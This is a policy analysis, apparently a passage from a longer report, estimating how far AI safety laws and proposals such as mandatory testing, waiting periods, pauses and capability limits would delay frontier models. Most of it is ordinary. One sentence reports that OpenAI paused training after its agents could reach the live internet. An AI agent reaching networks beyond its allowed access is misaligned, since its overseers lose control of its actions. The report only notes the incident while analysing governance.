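Companies' public statements, such as Meta's about Europe, are weaker evidence because a company may blame a law it dislikes. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called uncertainty a central concern for the industry, because companies without clear rules had to deal with officials' personalities and politics as well as policy. This concern was about improvised federal action, not state safety laws. No developer appears to have reported postponing or shrinking a training run because it couldn't tell what SB 53 or the RAISE Act required.

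In *Stuck in translation*, which draws on interviews in digital health, a project manager at a drug company called the company's own legal and compliance staff a "major obstacle" because they had little experience with digital health and faced confusing rules. A head of regulation at a drug company said that many partly relevant rules delayed projects. Participants also described a "caution first" culture in such companies, which are used to strict approval processes. Frontier AI developers grew without that culture, so their lawyers probably delay fewer projects.

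These interviews show that people in the industry believe the mechanism exists, but the interviews don't measure it. Even for medical devices, a heavily studied field, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* found that the claim that regulatory delay reduces innovation rested largely on self-reports until 2026. Of the two newer works it cites, one is another survey and the other is an economic model in which a slow assessment uses up a device's patent term. That loss hardly applies to an AI model whose lead may last only a few weeks.

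### First-of-a-kind medical devices

The best measurements of uncertainty itself come from medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before companies can sell them. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) examined how this process affects incentives to innovate by comparing the first device of each new kind, such as the first coronary stent, with later devices of the same kind. Between 1977 and 2007, companies with the first device waited an average of 7.2 months longer for approval than companies with later devices, according to MDDI's *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

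Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the first medical device of its kind took about 34% longer to win approval than the first follow-on device. The report's percentages imply waits of roughly 28 months for the pioneer and 21 months for the follower. Stern estimated that the extra wait cost a pioneer at least 7% of its expected lifetime revenue from the product. Companies short of money were also 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers.

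Stern found that the first device of its kind took longer to approve mainly because companies didn't know what data to collect and submit, and the FDA didn't know how to judge it. The unfamiliarity of the technology mattered less. After the FDA published formal guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

The guidance may not have caused the whole 40% fall. The FDA could have written it once its staff had gained enough experience to work faster anyway, and companies could have learned from earlier applications. But the fall is large, and it is consistent with the pioneers' longer waits.

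The size of the delay doesn't carry over to California or New York, where no official has to approve a model. But the same cause could delay models wherever a reviewer examines them without published criteria, as in the US government's voluntary review. A frontier developer also resembles the pioneers in Stern's study more than the followers, since each flagship model may have abilities that no reviewer has assessed before. A seven-month delay would be very damaging in AI, where a record-setting model typically led for only 28 days in mid-2026. A proportional delay would be much shorter. Stern's pioneers lost 16% to 21% of the time they could expect to have the market to themselves, and the same share of 28 days is about four to six days.

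Another study of medical devices suggests that liability can sometimes replace waiting for regulatory review. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* links FDA records with patents and insurance claims and finds that loosening the rules led to more and better devices, especially from smaller and less experienced firms. Serious injuries didn't increase, and they fell where companies faced more liability. Relying more on liability and less on regulation might also work for ordinary AI failures. It is riskier for catastrophes, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate the victims.

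### Apps withdrawn after the GDPR

A more drastic response is to withdraw a product or never launch it. Janßen and colleagues studied this by following 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app launches then fell by 47%. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32%.

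The University of Oxford (2022) published a rebuttal that blamed Google for much of the fall in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps not updated for newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. On March 29, 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. Apple's store, whose developers were subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, similar to its earlier losses.

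The timing of the losses supports the rebuttal. By its figures, the Play Store lost about 620,000 apps by the end of April and another 750,000 between May 19 and October. In Janßen and colleagues' economic theory, developers keep weak apps on sale until the law takes effect and then withdraw them. Almost half the losses came too early to fit that theory. Apple isn't a perfect comparison, because its $99 yearly fee had probably already driven out many apps that earned almost nothing. Still, "a third" is almost certainly too high an estimate of the GDPR's effect.

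Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers avoids the problem of Google's purge. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third complained that they didn't know the regulation's details. One said they had removed several small apps to "minimize the risk" in an uncertain legal situation. The survey reached only developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the effect, but developers who disliked the law may also have exaggerated the harm it did them.

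These withdrawals are the clearest example of legal doubt keeping finished products from the public, but most of the products earned little money. An app that earns €500 a year isn't worth an hour of a lawyer's time, whereas a flagship AI model can earn millions of dollars a day. If the effect carries over to frontier developers, it should appear first in models that bring in little revenue, such as research previews and free open-weight models. A company might cancel one of those without anyone outside noticing.

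### Lawsuits to halt development

Plaintiffs can also ask a court to stop development, which could cause far more delay than any fine. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair business practices, rather than SB 53, and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI,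 Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) covered the case the next day.

There is no sign that the suit has delayed anything so far. It gives a company little reason to postpone a particular launch, because the plaintiffs object to the development of advanced AI as a whole. In the formula above, a week's wait would leave Δp close to zero. Eighteen days after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week hold on pretraining, but it attributed the hold to alignment and security work.

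The suit may have more effect on what companies say. The complaint quotes Altman's and Amodei's warnings about catastrophe, along with the passage on insurance from Anthropic's prospectus. A cautious lawyer might now advise executives to talk less about danger. SB 53 limits how far a company can follow that advice, because large developers must still publish their risk assessments and may not mislead the public about them.

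Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models. The motion probably didn't cause the pause, which came after OpenAI discovered that its agents could reach the live internet.

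In October, eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for such alignment, so if a court granted the order in those words, OpenAI could have to stop an important part of its research without knowing what would allow it to resume.

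None of these cases depends on a frontier safety law, so they are poor evidence that such laws cause delay. Claims Journal's account suggests that states and private groups have turned to the courts partly because the federal government has declined to regulate AI on a large scale.

### Whether clearer law would save time

Some supporters of regulation argue that a clear statute would speed up releases because lawyers would know what is enough to comply. SB 53 already contains several safe harbors, which protect a company that takes a specified step. For example, a system card can serve as the transparency report. According to the statute's text as reproduced by AGORA, California may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. New York's law has a similar provision.

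None of these safe harbors protects a company from a negligence suit. In American law, obeying a safety statute usually counts as evidence of care but isn't conclusive. A compliant system card would therefore do little to reassure a lawyer worried about a catastrophe. A stronger safe harbor would protect any developer that passed specified tests, but legislators would first have to decide which tests were good enough, and lenient tests would protect careless companies too.

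A single national standard would keep states from counting training computation in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions on which states could disagree, such as whether a developer must count the computing used to generate synthetic data, or count part of a run twice if it failed and had to restart. A model could then fall under one state's law and not another's. This matters mainly to developers near a law's computation threshold, who might shrink a training run to stay below it. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, so that companies can know before training whether the law will apply.

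A national standard would save the largest developers some paperwork but probably very little time before release, because the California and New York laws are already very similar and neither requires a company to delay release.

The evidence that clarity saves time is better where officials review products, and the best measurement is Stern's 40% reduction in review time. If published criteria shortened the US government's review of up to 30 days by the same proportion, a developer would save up to 12 days, though the figure could be very different for AI. The evidence from Europe is weaker, because clearer answers from regulators about data-protection law were only one possible reason late releases became rarer there.

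Clear rules also go out of date. SB 1047 would have used the amount of computing used in training to determine which models it covered. Less than three weeks before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A company could check its own accounts to see whether it had to comply, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

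## How much delay the proposed rules would add

Some of the rules under discussion in December 2026 would require audits without making any release wait for them, while others would set limits meant to delay AI progress by a year or more. Congress has not enacted any of them, and legislation there has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January and plan to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

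When the administration unveiled a voluntary agreement with AI companies on September 29, the vice president said it prefers working with them to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after Trump's new term for AI. The accord creates no legal duties, but it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

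Amodei's essay of November 30 goes much further, proposing a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of progress across the industry. Lotz reports that Amodei wants this law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. Companies would still have to follow state laws such as Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026 with Anthropic's support.

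The table gives a rough range of delay for each kind of proposal, assuming that a developer takes 180 days to produce each new model. The ranges are based on forecasts and on past tests and holds.

| Proposal | What would have to wait | Release delay per model | Development delay per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider disclosure and risk assessments | Usually nothing | None to a few days | None to a few days |
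| Outside audits | Usually nothing | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | None | None, or very little |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block | Release, and perhaps training and internal use | 0 to 30 days, longer if blocked | 0 to 15 days, longer if blocked |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before use in AI research | Research with the new model | None directly | 10 to 45 days |
| Pauses until safeguards catch up | Training or internal use | Up to the length of the pause | A few days to six weeks, or longer |
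| Agreed limits on capability | The next gain in capability | Depends on the limit | None to more than a year in total |

### Disclosure, audits and embedded evaluators

The most ambitious disclosure proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have companies report how they use their computing power. Each company would log every computing job and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

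Companies would not have to delay any model for such a report. Engineers would need to build the logging system, but they would do most of that work once. The reports matter more as a way to enforce other rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators would need them to enforce nearly any limit on AI research, because a company could otherwise break the limit using chips that nobody was monitoring.

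Amodei's first principle is more likely to delay development. It would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, whereas the California and New York laws tie their reports on each model to its release. A developer could assess a training run while waiting for chips, but it can't finish assessing a new model until the model exists, so some of that work could delay internal use. The best evidence of how long this takes is Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February. A fuller assessment might take several days.

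Audits should cause even less delay. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of these has to finish before a particular launch. But if a law required a clean audit before release, the audit would become a form of mandatory testing and could cause the same delays.

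Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors work inside some banks. They would take up some of the safety staff's time, but they could shorten the final tests before a launch because they would already know the company's systems. There is no sign that the evaluators working inside Anthropic have delayed a model. An evaluator could delay a launch by finding a serious problem, but the company would probably have had to fix it anyway.

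### Mandatory testing with power to block

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for compulsory outside tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment. In November, Amodei said it should also be able to block training and internal use. The June proposal would mostly delay releases, but with the added powers the government could also stop a company's research.

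A model that passes the test could be released without delay if testing overlapped with launch preparations, or delayed by up to 30 days, the full length of the US government's voluntary review. If a model fails, the delay would depend on how long the developer takes to fix it. Anthropic needed about two weeks to fix Fable 5 in June.

A shortage of testers could make the wait much longer. A single government team that spent 20 business days on each model could test 13 a year. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship model about every seven weeks, or about 15 a year between them. At that rate, the team would be two models, or eight weeks of work, behind after a year, even if no other company submitted anything. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

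OpenAI has proposed a different way to prevent a backlog. Under its federal blueprint, developers would have to submit models for government evaluation before release, but the government couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint's main requirements depend on the government having enough capacity to evaluate models. If the government had too few testers, the deadline would lead to less testing instead of longer delays.

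Disagreements over test results could also add delay. Amodei wants a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. If he is right, the longest delays would come from borderline cases, where more testing might not settle the disagreement.

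### A wait before a model can help build its successor

Amodei's most unusual proposal, aimed at recursive self-improvement, would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During the 14 days, its researchers may still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

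Most safety rules can delay a model's release while research continues, but this one would let a company sell a model while its own researchers were still waiting to use it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts this as an advantage because the public would see a model's abilities before the company used them to build something stronger. The rule would have to cover rivals too, or they could buy access to the new model and use it in their own research.

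The earlier figures for a 180-day generation, from 93% of the normal rate of progress with a 14-day wait to 67% with a 90-day wait, assume that all work on the next model stops. Researchers would actually continue with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of d days delays the next model by only

b = d × (1 − 1/s).

Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. Work that takes researchers 60 days with the old model would take 50 days with the new one, so they would lose ten days by using the old model. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 30 days.

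| Length of wait | Rate if all work stops | Rate if the new model would double research speed | Rate if it would add 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 60 days | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| 90 days | 67% | 80% | 92% |

The last column is probably closest to the present, because each flagship model is usually a moderate improvement on one released a couple of months earlier. The slowdown would be larger if AI took over more of the research, because each generation might then take less time and the same wait would affect more of it. If each model doubled research speed, a 60-day wait would cut the rate of progress to 67% of its no-wait level for a 60-day generation, compared with 86% for a 180-day generation.

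The waits would also add up, because each late model would delay the next. Lifland estimated the combined effect with a computer model of AI progress, assuming that a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. In the typical result, AI became able to fully automate AI research about two months later than it would have without the wait, and able to do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait delayed these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

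Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are more than twice as long as a single wait because several generations of models would have to wait, but they are much shorter than if research stopped during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made the simpler assumption that research would stop, and multiplied six generations by 14 days to get 84 days.

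The two forecasts agree partly because they come from the same model, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Lifland warns that his figures are the middle of a very wide range. His figures depend on AI soon doing most of the work of improving AI. If that doesn't happen, older models will remain nearly as useful for research as newer ones, and waiting will slow progress only slightly. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

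A company might avoid the delay by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The wait would initially be ten days and might rise to 90, counted from when the company filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The company could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing.

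Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the device that slows a nuclear reactor. Most published criticism comes from people who think the waiting period is too weak. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and Lifland wants a longer wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to do AI research.

### Pauses until safeguards catch up

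Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. The delay would depend on how far behind the safeguards were. There would be none if they were ready, but a company that couldn't solve the problem might have to wait indefinitely. The only real evidence comes from developers' own pauses in 2026, which ranged from less than a week at OpenAI to at least six weeks at Anthropic.

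A pause in pretraining directly delays the next model but may have much less effect on later ones. Anthropic's six-week hold could make its next model six weeks late, but Lifland estimates that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. His estimate is low because the company continues its other research during the hold and can use what it learns to catch up. A pause that also stopped this research would cause a much longer delay.

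Some supporters think such rules might not slow progress. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be just as fast. This is plausible for pauses that prevent an accident, but a regulator can't know in advance which pauses will prevent one.

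Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but says nobody has settled how this would work. The AI Futures Project also sees a risk of abuse, since a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

### Agreed limits on capability

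The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on a series of limits on capability itself. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

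Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the idea, but Anthropic has doubts about the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. If so, the limit could change how companies improve their models without slowing development much.

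A limit that worked would take effect at the end of the critical path, because a company couldn't pass it early by adding staff or chips. The delay would depend entirely on where developers set the limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a limit above that rate would cause no delay. If the limit were seven points a year, the best models would take two years to improve as much as they otherwise would have in one.

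Limits on computing might be easier to enforce. The newsletter version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes letting companies use only 15% of their computing for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the share in its example. Larsen and Dean estimate that this cap would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year if it started in January 2027. This is another forecast from the AI Futures Project, so it has the same weaknesses as the estimates for the waiting period.

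Supporters of these limits and of the waiting period want to delay AI development. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they became dangerous. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. If a critic shows that such a rule would slow AI development, that only shows the rule would work as intended. The critic still has to argue that the time would be badly spent or that someone else would take the lead.

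### Rivals who would not wait

China wouldn't have to follow an American law. Amodei usually puts the US lead at six to 12 months at most. Lifland's larger estimate is that the 60- to 90-day wait would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, that delay would use up 29% to 83% of the lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from renting American data centers remotely. Lifland thinks this isn't enough because making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China.

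Parrack argues that the US could slow down and still stay ahead of China because its main advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Even if a 90-day wait cut the American developer's research speed to 67% of its normal level, it would still be about 1.27 times as fast as its rival. But that margin could disappear if China pooled its chips in one project or if export controls failed.

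The margin would also matter less if Chinese developers could steal American models or train their own on the American models' answers. Parrack thinks the US lead is largely an illusion until companies can prevent this, and that slower development would give them time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy.
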